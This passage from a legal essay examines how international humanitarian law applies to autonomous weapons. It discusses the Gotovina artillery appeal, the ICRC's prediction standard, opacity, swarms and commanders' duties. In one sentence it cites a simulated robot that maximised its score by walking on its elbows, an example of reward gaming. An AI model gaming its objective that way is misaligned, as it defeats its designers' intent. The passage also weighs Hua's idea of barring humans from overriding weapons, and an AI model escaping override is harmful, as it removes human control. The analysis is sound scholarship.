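The second case began with Operation Storm in August 1995, when the Croatian army retook the Krajina region. Its artillery shelled four towns, including Knin, the Serb capital. SENSE Centar, a news service that covered the tribunal, reported from the trial judgment that about 600 projectiles hit Knin on 4 August and another 300 the next day. General Ante Gotovina was in command.

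The trial judges had to work out from the craters whether the gunners had aimed at military targets. They decided that if a projectile landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target, the gunners had aimed at that target. They treated every impact further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Mladen Markač, who had commanded special police, to 18.

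The figure of 200 metres did not come from any of the three witnesses who had testified about accuracy.

| Witness | Weapon and distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range and 5 m sideways from internal causes, plus 18 to 60 m for each external factor, such as wind |
| Marko Rajčić, Croatian artillery chief | 130 mm gun at 26 km | About 15 m along the axis and 70 to 75 m in distance |
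| Andrew Leslie, UN officer in Knin | 130 mm guns and BM-21 rocket launchers | A first shot within 400 m would be acceptable |

A single margin is hard to derive from these figures. Konings named four external factors: muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density. If each added its maximum of 60 metres in the same direction as the internal error, a shell could miss by 55 + 4 × 60 = 295 metres. If the errors were independent, a more typical combined figure would be the square root of 55² + 4 × 60², or about 132 metres. Both results are for a distance of 14.5 kilometres, but the guns that shelled Knin stood 25 to 27 kilometres away, and Konings had said that errors grow with distance.

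In its appeal judgment in *Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, the ICTY (2012) unanimously rejected the margin. The trial judges had not linked it to any evidence or explained how they arrived at it. They had also applied it to all four towns, although the towns' distances from the guns differed by as much as eight kilometres, the wind could have differed, and the rocket launchers were less accurate than the guns.

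The five appeal judges split three to two on the consequences. The majority held that without a reliable margin, they could not rule out that every projectile had been aimed at a legitimate target. In Knin, some might have been aimed at passing military vehicles. Since the other evidence depended heavily on the crater analysis, the majority found that nobody could reasonably conclude beyond reasonable doubt that the shelling was unlawful, and acquitted both men.

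Judges Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissented. According to SENSE Centar, Agius noted that at least 50 projectiles had landed 300 to 700 metres from the nearest military target, and that Gotovina's own artillery commander had put the error below 200 metres. Gotovina's lawyers argued that only 13 impacts would have fallen outside Leslie's 400-metre margin, and the prosecution did not rebut this. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal's *The ICTY Appeals Judgement in Prosecutor v Gotovina and Markač*, both dissenters also accused the majority of applying the wrong standard of review.

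The acquittals mean only that the prosecution had not proved the shelling unlawful. The appeal judges expressly took no position on whether using weapons with particular margins of error would be lawful. They also refused to consider whether some kinds of artillery are inherently indiscriminate when used in towns, because the prosecution had raised the argument too late.

Their objection to the 200-metre margin would apply at least as strongly to a single accuracy score for an autonomous weapon. A court would need to know how often the software picks the wrong object in that terrain and weather and against that enemy, and Shaya's tests suggest that scores from elsewhere would not be a reliable guide. The craters would also be less informative. When a shell misses, one can measure the distance to the nearest target, but a munition that mistakes a civilian truck for a radar may hit the truck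 dead centre, so the distance to the nearest real target would not measure its error.

### Artillery and mines

The law has treated unguided artillery and mines very differently, although nobody could predict the effect of an individual shell or mine. For artillery, states have mostly relied on the general rules. Gunners have to choose a lawful target and take account of how widely the shells will scatter around it, but they do not have to know where each shell will land. The same gun may therefore be lawful against a trench in a field but unlawful against one beside a market.

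States added special rules for mines. The 1907 Hague convention on naval contact mines required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. Rules for landmines followed in 1980, and in 1996 states tightened them with requirements on fencing, monitoring and how long the mines could stay active. Most states still thought these rules inadequate for mines that a person sets off, and in 1997 they agreed to ban those. Mines designed to be set off by vehicles remain lawful, subject to restrictions. The ban binds only the states that accept it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving.

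Artillery and mines differ mainly in whether a person chooses the target and in how long the commander's judgement has to stay correct. A shell lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire, so the gunner's information is usually still roughly correct. A mine may stay active for years, after the soldiers have gone and farmers have come back. In the radar hunt, the commander's judgement has to stay correct for two hours, which is much closer to artillery. But as with a mine, the target is whatever passes the sensor.

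States have at least once treated target-seeking sensors as the less dangerous option. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but exempts some with fewer than ten. Each bomb must, among other things, be able to detect and engage a single target object, and have electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons, so the negotiators in effect preferred a few autonomous bombs to hundreds without sensors. The exemption applies only to small numbers, and lawyers read "target object" as referring to vehicles and equipment rather than people.

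### What counts as one attack

Most of these rules apply to "an attack", and it is unclear what that means when one activation leads to many strikes. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive. In the 2005 trial judgment against Pavle Strugar, which the Case Matrix Network excerpts, the ICTY adopted the ICRC's interpretation that an attack is a "combat action". Neither definition makes clear when an attack by a loitering munition begins, or whether twenty munitions carry out one attack or twenty.

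Bruun and colleagues found a range of views on when an attack begins. The earliest plausible point is when the activated weapon starts comparing sensor readings with its target profile, and the latest is when it uses force. In the radar hunt, these moments could be two hours apart. Some of the experts in Stockholm held that every shot is an attack. The United States has argued that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack.

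The answer determines when the commander has to exercise foresight. If the attack begins at activation, the commander must make the legal assessment then, and it has to cover the next two hours. If each strike is a new attack that begins when the munition dives, the law requires a new assessment when no human is making a decision, so either someone has to be watching or the commander has to make the assessment in advance. If activation is only one step in a larger attack, the commander may be able to spread the assessment over the whole operation and revise it as reports come in.

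The ICRC combines two of these positions. It treats each engagement as a separate attack, but holds that all of them begin at activation, because humans must make the assessment and cannot make it later. It supports this with the 1996 rules on landmines, which impose several duties from the moment someone lays the mine. The comparison works well for a weapon that nobody can control after launch, but is less convincing if an operator can follow the munitions on a screen and call them off, since a human could then make part of the assessment after activation.

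Whether strikes count as one attack or several also affects proportionality. Suppose the munitions are to destroy ten radars, and the commander expects that nine strikes will harm no civilians but that one, near a hamlet, will kill five. If the ten strikes form one attack, the commander weighs the five deaths against the destruction of all ten radars, which might open the way for an air campaign. If they are separate attacks, the commander has to weigh the five deaths against the destruction of the one radar near the hamlet.

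Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have stated that they assess military advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts this up to a point. In its example, a commander who uses loitering munitions against radars as part of a concerted operation against the enemy's air-defence system may judge the value of each strike in light of that operation. If the strikes have no such connection, the commander must assess each one separately. The ICRC also insists that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise a commander could activate a weapon for a month, treat the month as one attack, and weigh almost any harm against the advantage of winning the war.

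Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, however "attack" is defined, so a commander could not avoid every obligation by arguing that the attack had not yet begun.

### What the rules settle and what they leave open

The law of war does not require a commander to be certain of an attack's effects. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, Article 51(5)(b) concerns expected civilian harm and military advantage, and courts judge commanders by the information available at the time. These rules have always allowed artillery, although gunners know only the pattern in which their shells will fall. But a commander cannot rely on general confidence in a weapon and must assess each attack's surroundings, timing and expected advantage. The Orkan rocket attacks on Zagreb would have been unlawful even if the weapon had an excellent record elsewhere.

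The rules do not settle how much doubt may remain after that assessment. Under the commentary, a commander with "slight doubt" must look for more information, but it does not cover what to do if none is available. No treaty sets a maximum failure rate, and the tribunal declined to set one for artillery. Bruun and colleagues report that some experts would not welcome an explicit standard of foresight for autonomous weapons, because commanders need flexibility on the battlefield. Without such a standard, accidents would be harder to distinguish from violations.

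Another open question is whether knowing a weapon's pattern of errors is enough when the errors are in choosing the target. An artillery officer who knows the scatter of a gun can draw a circle on a map and check what is inside it. A commander who knows that software picks the wrong object once in fifty attacks cannot make a similar check unless someone has also found out which objects it gets wrong.

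## Why do some hold that the commander must be able to predict?

The ICRC holds that a commander may not activate an autonomous weapon without knowing whether anything besides its intended targets could set it off, and if so what, because doing so would be an indiscriminate attack. It published this argument in October 2025 and reissued it with light edits a few months later. The argument is the most detailed legal case for the prediction standard, and much of it applies rules that already bind states.

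### Why the judgement has to come first

No rule expressly forbids a commander to leave open which object will trigger a strike, but IHL assigns the legal judgement to people. The treaty's article on precautions, for instance, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software may compare a signal with a profile, but the ICRC holds that a person must decide whether the object is a military objective and whether the comparison is good enough for the attack to be lawful.

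These decisions depend on context that a sensor may not pick up. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them keeps legal protection from attack, but one who is taking them to help the enemy loses it during the theft. The thief's movements could look the same in both cases.

The commander has to make this judgement before activating the weapon, so the ICRC wants it to cover "any and all possible strikes". For distinction, whatever triggers a strike must be a military objective at that moment. For proportionality, the commander also has to consider who might be near it by then and how much military advantage destroying it would still bring.

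Some also demand predictability on moral grounds. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes it as a way of connecting a person's agency and intent to the eventual consequences of an attack. A commander who could not foresee those consequences would have caused them without meaningfully choosing them.

### Cutting down what can happen

To keep the possible strikes few enough to assess, the ICRC would limit where and for how long the weapon operates, how many strikes it makes and what types of target it attacks, and would keep it away from civilians altogether.

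The type of target matters partly because an object's legal status may change before the strike, as with the bus that carried troops for a while. Purely military objects are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. The ICRC expects that a merchant ship would seldom set off a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of military submarine. But if a weapon targets utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily set it off.

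People are the hardest case, since a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. Someone laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor readings as someone about to raise one. The ICRC would therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people, however predictable the weapons were in other respects.

Even for attacks on objects, prediction is only one of the ICRC's conditions. Its proposed limits on area, time and targets would also apply to weapons that are predictable enough, because their users still would not know the final target. The rules on precautions may require the commander to use another feasible weapon if it would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm. In 2019 the ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL, except in the narrowest scenarios and the simplest environments.

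### Blind firing

The central legal claim, as the ICRC puts it, is that using a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing" if commanders cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. Commanders cannot direct a weapon at a specific military objective if they do not know what will set it off, and they cannot limit effects they cannot foresee.

The ICRC proposes a treaty ban on weapons whose design prevents any user from foreseeing their effects, which it considers indiscriminate by nature. It proposes another ban on attacks in which a particular commander cannot foresee the weapon's effects.

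To avoid firing blindly, a user has to know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, what could go wrong, and how the weapon will respond to deception. The ICRC compares this with the knowledge needed to use guided bombs, which are not autonomous weapons. An officer using a laser-guided bomb has to know that a smoke screen can interfere with the laser, and one using a satellite-guided bomb has to know about false signals.

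The comparison is useful because the officer needs to know only which conditions make the bomb fail, not how to build a laser. But the comparison is less reassuring for learning systems. Engineers know from physics that smoke blocks laser light, whereas it took Shaya's experiments to show how badly a recognition network can perform when the ground behind the vehicles changes. An officer who would think to ask about smoke would have little reason to ask what kind of soil was in the training pictures.

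### How much prediction the wording requires

Much of the ICRC's wording is moderate and does not require a commander to foresee each dive of each munition. Users must account for changes in circumstances that are "reasonably foreseeable", predict the effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. The proposed bans cover weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain.

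"Any and all possible strikes" is much stricter. Taken literally, it would require the commander to ensure that even a strike caused by a one-in-a-million fault was lawful. No weapon could meet that standard. In the context of the rest of the paper, the phrase more plausibly means every kind of strike that a competent person would foresee, including mistaken ones.

Even on that reading, the standard is stricter for autonomous weapons than for guns, because the ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack. Suppose a gunner aims at a trench, knowing that 2% of the shells will land on a nearby house. The house is not the object of the attack, so the gunner weighs the expected damage to it against the value of the trench. But if an autonomous munition mistakes a civilian bus for a radar and attacks it, the bus is the object of the attack. The law allows some incidental harm, but it prohibits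 attacks directed at civilian objects. A commander who foresees a 2% chance of this mistake therefore cannot simply weigh it against the military advantage. They have to reduce the chance until they are reasonably satisfied that the mistake will not happen. The ICRC gives no figure for how low the chance must be.

It is also unclear how much the user must be able to explain. Under the treaty language that the ICRC proposes, a weapon is "unpredictable" unless its user can understand, predict and explain it. Read strictly, this would ban a weapon with an excellent and well-tested record if nobody could explain how its software recognises targets. The ICRC later backed less demanding language in a Geneva draft of August 2026, which prohibits use where the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Explainability appears in a separate provision, along with predictability, reliability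 and traceability. In the ICRC's view, the two provisions together implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. That month, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president renewed their call for a treaty. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) described the unpredictable weapons they want to ban as those whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, and did not mention explanation.

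The position paper is also inconsistent about learning systems. The concern in its executive summary is machine learning that lets a weapon change after activation. But its final recommendations list all weapons "which incorporate machine learning" among those likely to have unpredictable effects. This could include a radar-hunting munition whose training ended years ago. The ICRC's reasoning better supports the narrower version, since testers can at least examine a fixed network in the form the commander will use.

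### The argument from opacity

A separate argument applies even to systems whose training has ended. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, say that armies want automation because it is faster than a human operator and keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link. Both advantages matter most in complicated, changing places where an enemy is active. Programmers cannot write adequate rules for such places, partly because people often cannot say how they recognise something. So developers turn to machine learning, which usually makes the system opaque. Armies therefore have most reason to use opaque software where its behaviour is hardest to foresee.

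Kwik and Van Engers argue that opacity interferes with three legal duties. Before adopting a weapon, a state must be confident that the weapon can distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, but testers cannot list every situation in which an opaque system might fail. Before an attack, the commander must estimate the expected harm, but does not know how small changes in the surroundings would affect the weapon. After a suspected violation, the state must find the cause and prevent a repetition. They conclude that fully opaque systems are inconsistent with international humanitarian law.

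Under Kwik and Van Engers' test for control, a weapon is unlawful if there is "more than a remote possibility" that it could behave in an unforeseeable way. Yet they also accept that no weapon is completely accurate, and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. These statements are compatible if the test is about unforeseen kinds of behaviour rather than errors whose nature and frequency people already know. An artillery piece with a known scatter would then pass, while a recognition program that might have learned an undiscovered shortcut would struggle to pass, however high its test score.

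The conclusion also covers fewer weapons than it may seem to, because opacity comes in degrees. A system is not fully opaque if engineers can rank the inputs that most influence its output. Kwik and Van Engers think a commander needs "a reasonable understanding" of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand, and they do not expect commanders to analyse software when lives are at stake. Many supporters of the understanding standard could accept that requirement.

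### Describing what sets the weapon off

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, treats understanding as a step towards prediction. In the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue that users who cannot understand a system well enough cannot adequately predict what it will do, and so cannot make sound legal judgements about it. They want a treaty to prohibit such systems.

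Those who hold this view propose that, before using a weapon, the user should be able to describe the external conditions that will cause it to apply force. The user does not need to know the code. Moyes points out that people hold online meetings without understanding how the software works, because they know well enough what it does. He also compares the test with European data protection law, which he describes as giving people a right to a meaningful explanation of automated decisions about them.

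A weapon that changes its target profile during use would clearly fail the prediction requirement, since nobody could have described the new profile in advance. Minor and colleagues are more tentative about profiles learned from data. If developers have trained a system to find tanks but do not know which features it responds to, the user can say only that it attacks things that somehow look like tanks. This describes what the user wants the weapon to do but gives little indication of what will actually set it off. Moyes suggests that such profiles "might be considered" unacceptable.

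Testing could provide a better description. Trials might show, for example, that the software responds to tracked vehicles with turrets, works poorly at dusk, and sometimes mistakes excavators for tanks. A commander who knew this could check an area for excavators, even though nobody could explain the network. Minor and colleagues ask for a "sufficient working account" of the system, and such a description might qualify if the trials were broad enough.

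Landmines show that a commander must know more than what triggers a weapon. Minor and colleagues therefore also require that the commander know the place where the weapon will be used, and that its use be limited in area and time. They worry that diplomats are discussing technical remedies, such as recall or self-destruction, before settling what the human user must understand.

### Would the standard outlaw weapons already in use?

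Armed forces have long used weapons whose exact targets nobody can predict, which is an obvious objection to the claim that a commander who does not know the target is firing blindly. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) gives anti-radiation missiles and the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles as examples.

The ICRC can reply that a commander who does not know the individual target can still know what kinds of object could become one. A ship's defensive gun responds to objects that approach at certain speeds and on certain paths. Few civilian objects do that on the open sea, and an operator can usually stop the gun. The ICRC treats the usual practice of keeping such weapons away from civilians as evidence that its limits are workable. The ICRC (2026) has also said in an advocacy paper that it aims only to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons,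 not to ban them all.

This reply works well for the ship's gun but less well for an anti-radiation missile fired towards a town. If the enemy switches off its radar, the missile may find another transmitter. A strict prediction standard would put some uses of that missile in doubt. Supporters can answer that those uses always deserved more scrutiny, and that a practice is not lawful just because it is old.

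But the ICRC recommends a new treaty rule to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, and acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. A commander who uses such a missile near civilians would therefore break the proposed rule, but might not break existing law.

### Probabilities for shells and for swarms

The ICRC's most far-reaching claim is that complex swarms would likely be indiscriminate by nature. It bases this on its doubt that probabilities alone allow a commander to anticipate a swarm's effects. In its conclusion, the ICRC refers to "machine learning-based" weapons, although a swarm can also run on written rules.

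Gunners rely on probabilities too, so the ICRC's supporters have to explain what makes a swarm different. The best answer is that the probabilities come from different sources. Crews have fired the same type of shell many times, its errors have physical causes such as wind, and the shells scatter around a point that the gunner chose. A swarm's errors depend on what its members encounter, including whatever the enemy puts in front of them, and on the data they exchange. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further, arguing that nobody can validate and verify a swarm's collective behaviour and that using one may therefore violate international law.

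Communication between munitions can also make errors occur together without changing their average number. Suppose each of 20 munitions has a 2% chance of striking the wrong object, for an average of 0.4 wrong strikes per mission. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more wrong strikes is about one in 26,000. If the munitions instead share their findings so completely that they are either all right or all wrong, the average is still 0.4, but the chance that all 20 strike wrong objects is one in 50. A commander who knows only the error rate of a single munition cannot tell which of these swarms they are launching.

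This is a good reason to reject probabilities that nobody has measured for the swarm as a whole, but not to reject all probabilities. If testers had flown the same small swarm many times over open sea, and its members exchanged little information, a commander might know its pattern of errors well enough to use the swarm there.

The claim that swarms are indiscriminate by nature faces another difficulty. The ICRC holds that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in "all" of its normal or expected circumstances. In a Brussels lecture, *Risks to IHL Compliance*, Kwik (2026) presented the statement that an AI system is unlawful if it cannot distinguish lawful targets from others, then asked what follows if someone uses it in a desert. If no civilians are in the area, even a swarm that behaves strangely can hit nothing protected except wounded or surrendering soldiers. An army that approved a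 swarm only for such places could argue that no other circumstances are normal or expected. The ICRC's supporters could answer that weapons seldom stay where their designers intended. That is a strong argument for strict limits on use, but a weaker one for calling the weapon unlawful everywhere.

*Regulating armed swarms under international law* (Pollard, 2024) reaches a narrower conclusion that is easier to defend. It concludes that a significant number of autonomous swarm attacks would violate the proportionality rule if judged when commanders authorise deployment. Other attacks could still be lawful, so the answer depends on the place and the mission.

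### Who needs an explanation, and when

Wood accepts that commanders must be able to predict what a weapon will do, but denies that they need explanations of its behaviour. Soldiers learn in training when a weapon works, and they can act on this without knowing how to repair or design the weapon. Wood thinks explanations are mainly useful to designers and people who investigate unexpected behaviour. Explanations may do harm if users assume that a system that provides them is less likely to make mistakes.

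The objection is persuasive as far as the commander is concerned, but developers and reviewers may still need the explanation before the attack. If developers discover that a network relies on the ground around a vehicle, they can retrain it, or reviewers can forbid its use on other kinds of ground. The commander then needs only the resulting instruction.

Kwik and Van Engers give the example of a Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Investigators found that a main cause was insufficient attention to finding the system's weaknesses during its design. The operators did not know about these weaknesses, so they could not guard against them.

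Requiring more explanation can also make a weapon worse. The Asser Institute (2024), a Dutch research centre for international law, points out that software people can follow is typically simpler. Simpler software may make more errors. Suppose an explainable program misidentifies four objects in a hundred and an opaque one misidentifies one. Insisting on the explainable program could lead to more civilian deaths. *Performance or Explainability?* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2023) argues that IHL sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that once a weapon meets both minimums, performance should come first. This is more convincing than requiring users to be able to explain everything, but it leaves states to decide how much explanation is the minimum.

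After an attack, explanation has a different purpose. If a munition has hit a bus, the army needs to know why before it launches others with the same software. Kwik and Van Engers note that finding the cause is especially difficult when the weapon destroys itself on impact. Unless the designers made it transmit its sensor readings or store them elsewhere, investigators may have little to examine besides the wreckage.

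## Why do others hold that sufficient understanding is enough?

Lawyers who reject the prediction standard still think a commander must foresee something. Most say it is enough to foresee that the weapon's attacks will be lawful, which may be possible without knowing what the weapon will do. They base this view on duties commanders already have towards civilians and their own troops.

### Predicting lawfulness instead of actions

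In *At the Crossroads of Control* (2017), the legal scholar Alan Schuller proposed a test of "reasonable predictability", which Hua (2020) describes in detail in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*. The user must be able to reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL. If so, nobody has to approve its attacks or supervise it, because Schuller accepts that programming alone can provide lawful control. The user has to predict only the behaviour that matters to the law. In the radar hunt, the user would not need to predict which end of the square the munitions search first unless, for example, one end has a market that closes at noon.

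Schuller thinks near-certainty is unattainable because software is complex and battlefields are confusing. But a standard below reasonable predictability would encourage users to blame violations on malfunctioning computers.

The test still rules out some weapons, and Just Security's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill* uses Schuller's term "functional delegation" to explain which ones. On this view, a machine that selects a target has not decided anything, because people gave it a goal and some latitude in reaching it. But if people create a weapon whose destructive effects they cannot predict, they give up their duty to decide who dies, and the weapon is unlawful in itself.

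The ICRC could accept much of this. It differs from Schuller mainly in that it asks the commander to assess all the possible strikes and wants strict limits on area, time and targets even for predictable weapons.

Hua endorses Schuller's test as a minimum but argues that it considers how the weapon interacts with the battlefield and not how it interacts with its operator. If a person can override the weapon, whether an attack is lawful also depends on when that person steps in. Hua therefore wants developers to test each weapon with different operators as well as in different terrain and weather.

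### A weapon that asks for help

Peter Margulies proposed a standard of "dynamic diligence" in *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable* (2017). According to Hua, Margulies first devised it as a form of superiors' responsibility for their subordinates, with the weapon as the subordinate. Under this standard, the weapon must be able to request human review in riskier settings, such as a city with civilians, and a human must be able to override it at any time.

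The human does not always have to use that power. Margulies thinks it is an empirical question whether human involvement protects civilians or puts them at greater risk, since people make mistakes out of anger and fear. If the weapon performs as well as a human or better, IHL would not require anyone to intervene. Human approval may also not be feasible when the weapon has to react very quickly.

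Under this standard, a radar-hunting munition might attack on its own in open country, but send a picture to an operator and wait for approval if the apparent radar was near houses. This works only if the munition detects the houses, and software that mistakes a truck for a radar may also fail to recognise a school. A rule based on a map would be safer, such as requiring approval within a kilometre of any known building.

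### Constant care without approving each attack

Hua goes further than Schuller or Margulies, and starts from the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. No treaty defines constant care. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY described the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute". The *Tallinn Manual*, in which legal experts restate the law on cyber operations, says that commanders should have technical experts available where feasible. Hua finds no minimum level of human control in any of these sources. Since constant care is meant to spare civilians, Hua argues that it requires human control only where that control helps to spare them.

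Roff and Moyes disagree in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats. They argue that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's signal, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. They want a human to make a legal judgement about each attack, so that a weapon cannot move from one attack to the next by itself. Otherwise, they fear, decision-makers will be so far removed from the battlefield that they can hardly predict outcomes.

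Hua replies that a learning system may have more information about the battlefield than the people supervising it. Intelligence reaches them slowly, and there can be too much for human analysts to process. If the system is also fast and opaque, a supervisor cannot tell when it is about to make a mistake, so their approval means little.

Hua even suggests that the law could require designers to prevent humans from overriding some future weapons. The example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing only against itself and found moves that human players had not considered. A weapon might similarly find an attack that kills fewer civilians but looks wrong to its supervisor, who would then override it and choose something worse. (Hua's own illustration contains a slip. The target that the supervisor prefers leads to fewer civilian casualties than the weapon's choice,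 which would justify the override.)

The comparison with Go is weak because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could play millions of games and learn from each result. Nobody can rehearse an attack on a real town millions of times, and there is no agreed way to score whether civilian harm was excessive. A supervisor who sees a strange choice of target cannot tell whether the software has found a better option or made an error. Shaya's networks did so badly in unfamiliar places that, for now, it is safer to assume an error. Hua, however, is writing about future weapons and accepts that some may need human control.

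Hua also proposes "optimal predictability", a stricter standard than Schuller's. Compliance must be at least reasonably predictable, and where feasible, developers must also program the weapon to maximise the probability of compliance. A soldier under fire has no time to look for the least harmful option, but many learning systems already choose whatever scores best against a goal, so Hua thinks making compliance the goal would take almost no extra effort. Hua underestimates how hard it is to define that goal. A system can maximise its score in ways its designers did not intend, as the simulated robot that learned to walk on its elbows did.

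### The ordinary duties of command

Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article by a US Army lawyer, offers a more practical version of the understanding standard. Commanders do not control each pull of a trigger. They control the operation as a whole, and they are responsible for making sure their forces obey the law. Miller would therefore define meaningful human control as the control that commanders need to meet that responsibility. An autonomous weapon must allow them to:

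- understand its capabilities and limitations, and explain these to their forces
- limit at least when and where it operates
- investigate effectively if it does something unexpected

Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a similar test based on time, geography and discernment. Miller's duty to investigate also covers what the commander does after something goes wrong.

Miller illustrates the model with an imaginary anti-tank weapon. In tests, it identifies tanks reliably but mistakes civilian objects for targets slightly more often than a human would. The commander can send it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. That frees the attack helicopters to support the infantry in the towns, where human pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians.

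Where a weapon is used can greatly change the risk to civilians. Suppose the weapon attacks one in every hundred civilian trucks it encounters, and its errors are independent. The chance that it attacks at least one is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵) if five trucks pass during the mission, and about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) if 200 pass. The commander understands the weapon equally well in both cases, but could reasonably be confident of lawful conduct only in the first, if at all.

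For use closer to towns, Miller would add controls such as digital maps of areas the weapon may not fire into. If the weapon cannot tell tanks from civilian vehicles in a city, a human has to approve or supervise its attacks there. The enemy may jam the link to the supervisor, so the commander should decide in advance whether the weapon continues or stops attacking when it loses contact. If the weapon cannot take such an instruction and the link is vulnerable, the commander has to plan as if nobody were supervising it.

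Miller compares an unforeseen strike with a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of a guidance error. The first such accident is probably not a violation, but the commander has to find out why it happened and prevent another. Michael Meier, an Army adviser on the law of war whom Miller interviewed, says the outcome depends on whether "the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable". That confidence is no longer reasonable if accidents continue and nobody acts on them.

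Explanation is more important to Miller's model than it first appears. If investigators cannot find out why the software acted as it did, Miller thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Miller also claims that an unintended action is truly unforeseeable only the first time. That is true if the investigation finds the underlying cause. If it finds only that the weapon attacked a bus, the next accident might involve a greenhouse, and the commander would be no better prepared for it.

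### What a commander would need to know

These theories do not include a full checklist, but one can be put together from them. In the radar hunt, a commander with sufficient understanding would know:

- **The purpose of the weapon.** The munitions are for attacking air-defence radars in open country. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, wants armies to define a weapon's "task and purpose" as precisely as they do for a unit of soldiers. Armies try not to send a unit trained for intense combat on a peacekeeping mission, and the same caution applies here.
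- **The conditions in which testers tried it.** These include the terrain, the weather, the angles of approach and the types of radar, so that the commander can judge how closely the square resembles them.
- **How it fails.** The commander needs to know which objects the software mistakes for radars and how often, and whether it tends to miss targets or to attack the wrong things.
- **How the enemy may deceive it.** This covers decoys, and jamming that could cut the munitions off from their operator.
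- **How to stop it.** Someone must know who can call a munition off, how late in its dive this is still possible, and what it does if it loses contact.

The theories are weakest on deception. The ICRC expects users to know how a weapon responds to deception, but Miller discusses jamming and not decoys. None of the five items requires the commander to read code.

How much a commander needs to understand about a weapon depends on where it is used. Corn compares the anti-personnel mine with the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles. Neither can tell a soldier from a civilian, but only the mine has caused an outcry, because navies use the Phalanx where it will rarely encounter anything but missiles. The ship's commander therefore needs to know little about how the gun recognises its targets. However, the Phalanx's record is a poor guide to other places, and the ICRC sees a trend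 towards looser limits on where, and against what, armed forces use autonomous weapons.

### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Supporters of the understanding standard often compare weapons with subordinates, such as a sergeant sent to clear a village. Corn even calls soldiers autonomous weapon systems. Armies may lawfully send soldiers into battle, although no training covers every situation and some soldiers commit war crimes. According to Corn, the law allows this because training and responsible command create "compliance confidence", a well-founded expectation that soldiers will use their judgement lawfully. Corn sees no reason to require zero risk from machines when the law does not require it from soldiers.

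But Corn also says the comparison is imperfect, because a unit's commander continues to influence soldiers through training, discipline and example but can do little more with an autonomous weapon than launch it. The closest human equivalent Corn offers is a replacement who goes into combat straight from initial training, and even that soldier picks up the attitudes of the unit. A field commander has to take the weapon's abilities largely on faith. Corn concludes that armies need more confidence in an autonomous weapon before they field it than they need in a new soldier.

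Corn thinks armies can achieve this, because a soldier's flaws may stay hidden until they lead to a crime, whereas experts can examine and debug software. The argument is plausible for software that follows written rules, but much less so for trained networks, which can also have hidden flaws, as Shaya's experiments with backgrounds showed.

Soldiers are also legally required to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and they can go to prison for war crimes. A commander's confidence in them depends partly on this, because it gives soldiers their own reasons not to shoot, which a munition doesn't have. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch accepts that fully autonomous weapons would resemble soldiers legally in some ways, but expects that their commanders would still escape liability in most cases. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that it is especially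 difficult to establish a superior-subordinate relationship between a person and such a weapon.

People also tend to fail in familiar ways. An experienced officer knows that tired soldiers overlook things and frightened ones shoot too early, and can often see the signs in time to rest or replace them. A network that misidentifies a vehicle because of the soil behind it shows no such signs. Miller's comparison of error rates leaves this out. A weapon might make half as many mistakes as a human and still be harder to use safely, if no officer would think to guard against its mistakes.

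Treating machines like soldiers can mislead people. *Meaningful Human Command* describes a hypothetical supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it has grown attached to the sergeant, when a quirk in its programming makes it favour familiar data. Anyone who believed in the attachment would predict the vehicle's behaviour poorly.

### Giving a machine a mission

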